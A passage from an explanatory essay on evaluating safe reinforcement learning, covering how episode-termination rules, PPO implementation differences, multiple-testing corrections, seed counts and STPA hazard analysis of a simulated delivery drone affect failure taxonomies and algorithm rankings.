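The rule that ends an episode after a fall can't explain most of the difference, though it was the obvious explanation. When Voelcker and colleagues also tested the Gym version without the rule, MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before.

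It mattered more for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which is given no reward and learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In its original tests on Gym, it learned various ways of moving. On the DeepMind version, it mostly learned to hold different poses, because poses are easy to tell apart and falling over no longer ended the episode.

Voelcker and colleagues argue that differences in the robots' joints and sensors should not affect results this much if both tasks represent the same problem, and that researchers routinely choose benchmarks by loose descriptions such as "legged robot". Their evidence covers one type of robot and four algorithms, and all four algorithms were first published with results on Gym. But it fits later work by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, who traced several of MBPO's failures on DeepMind tasks to its model. A taxonomy of MBPO's failures on the Gym tasks would probably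 have missed those faults.

The study measured reward, but rules for ending an episode can change cost even more. A robot that falls into a hazard on step 20 and stays there has a cost of 1 if the fall ends the episode and 981 if the episode continues to step 1,000. In CRAX, a fall ends the episode for five of the eight robots, so excess cost is not strictly comparable even within that suite. Each entry in a failure log should therefore include the version of the task and the reason the episode ended.

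### The same algorithm in different code

Researchers often take an algorithm from whichever software library is convenient. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that assumed that different implementations were equivalent. They tested this assumption by running five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five runs per game.

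Half of the runs with the Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL implementations beat the score of a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with the other two, RLlib and Tianshou. The three better implementations also differed significantly from one another on nine games.

Hundal and colleagues then searched the code of those three implementations for the cause. Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two, which stopped at 108,000 frames. With the same cap, Baselines' average score on the game Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the others, and the significant differences disappeared on three of the nine games. The implementations also differed in how they limited and averaged the updates to the network, but switching off those features did not remove the differences. On the game ChopperCommand, Baselines still scored about a sixth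 as much as the others, and the cause remains unknown.

A second experiment repeated an earlier study of DDPG on the HalfCheetah robot, using a different implementation. The results supported the earlier study's recommended batch size, but not its recommended network size or reward scale.

An unnoticed cap on episode length would be a serious problem in safe reinforcement learning. A robot that spends 2.5% of its time in hazards has a cost of 25 in a 1,000-step episode and 50 in a 2,000-step one. With a cost limit of 25, a policy that complies at 1,000 steps would be classified as a threshold miss if the default were 2,000.

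Differences in implementation could also explain part of P3O's uneven record. Tomilin and colleagues wrote their own version for CRAX, while Ramanujam and colleagues used the one in OmniSafe. Hundal and colleagues recommend comparing implementations before relying on them. For a failure taxonomy, this could mean running two libraries' implementations of each method on a few tasks. If a type of failure appears with only one implementation, engineers should suspect the code before the algorithm.

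### Many cells and few runs

The nine games also illustrate a statistical problem. Hundal and colleagues tested each of the 56 games separately and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the implementations were the same. With 56 tests, about three games would fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real differences.

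The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 56 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0009, and four of the nine games meet it. Of the six games that still differed after the change to episode length, only ChopperCommand meets it. The correction is strict and may discard real differences. It doesn't affect the study's main finding, because the gap between the better and worse implementations doesn't depend on these tests.

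A failure taxonomy increases the number of tests used to compare methods. Comparing two methods on eight tasks and five types of failure takes 40 tests. If the methods are identical and each test uses a 5% significance level, an average of two tests will show a false difference. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 87%.

With 40 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.00125, which is hard to reach with few runs. Suppose each method has 20 runs per cell, and one fails in 2 runs while the other fails in 9. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant as a single test but not after correction. To meet the corrected threshold, the first method would have to fail in none of its runs. Engineers can preserve some statistical power by naming two or three important cells in advance and treating differences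 elsewhere as leads to check with new seeds.

Reliable rankings may need more runs than most researchers can carry out. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on fourteen small classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each pairing, and treated the results as the true scores. They then simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 seeds by sampling from these runs, and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals missed the true scores. When all tasks had equal weight, the intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per pairing, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead.

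Faster simulators reduce the computing time. Tomilin and colleagues report that their full evaluation, mostly with ten seeds, takes two weeks on one graphics processor with CRAX and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. At 100 seeds, the same evaluation would take about 20 weeks with CRAX and nearly ten years with Safety-Gymnasium.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should not be the only evidence for an algorithm. They want more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included scientific tests.

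As an example, Jordan and colleagues compared two ways of exploring a small grid of four rooms, with a nearby goal worth 5 and a more distant one worth 10. One method gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the other starts episodes in rarely visited states. They ran each method 100 times and measured how close the policy came to the best possible one across the whole grid, whereas a benchmark would usually record only the reward from the normal starting point. Starting in rarely visited states improved the policy over more of the grid, which suggests using this method when important states are hard to reach.

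When researchers can do only one long run, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing the agent partway through, changing one component, running it briefly and then restoring it. The replay tests for hazard contacts work in much the same way. Engineers can use a count of failures by type to decide which component to change first.

### Starting from the hazards

Engineers can also define failure categories before seeing any failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, begins with the losses to prevent, such as injury or property damage. Analysts work back from these to the hazardous states that could lead to a loss, then to the control actions that could cause those states, and finally to the reasons a controller might take them.

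*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to learned policies. Analysts can examine a conventional drone's navigation and obstacle avoidance components separately, but a neural network that does both has no such parts. *RL-STPA* therefore divides the mission into phases and tests each under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow motors.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. For the obstacle-avoidance phase, they list four unsafe actions: failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, avoiding it too late, and avoiding it too weakly. They trained the drone with PPO for 20 million steps, then ran 20 test flights past a single tree at each wind speed.

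| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air, the drone always got past the tree but broke the 0.25 m rule on the way, a problem that the analysis revealed and the success rate would have hidden. The list also has an entry for avoiding an obstacle that isn't there, although the paper describes no such failure. If the categories had been drawn only from the logs, this entry would be missing, and nobody would have asked whether the test flights could have produced such a failure.

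Senczyszyn and colleagues are too generous in calling the drone safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. It broke their separation rule even without wind, and one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. They attribute the failures at 9 m/s mainly to avoiding too weakly, but they also note that some corrections were too strong, which that entry doesn't cover. They planned to retrain the drone with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for future work.

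Hazard analysis can miss causes that lie in the training process. An analyst who asks how a drone might hit a tree will think of wind and late turns, but probably not of an episode cap in a software library or a reward on the wrong scale. Researchers found those causes by examining code and logs. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, try to close this gap with DeepSTPA, which extends the analysis to the development process and to individual layers of the network. They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency braking system. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that analysts will find every way a loss might occur.

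The two approaches work better together. Engineers can list the hazards before testing, add the mechanisms they find in the development logs, and mark each entry as seen, possible but not seen, or impossible in this suite. "Hits a person" would be impossible on PointGoal1, which contains no people, so the engineers would know they need another test before the robot works near anyone.

Writing the hazard list takes expert time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an STPA specialist and two reinforcement learning experts met regularly from February to August 2023 to work on two analyses. One analysis, of a controller for insulin injections, did not cover the settings in which patients would use the device.
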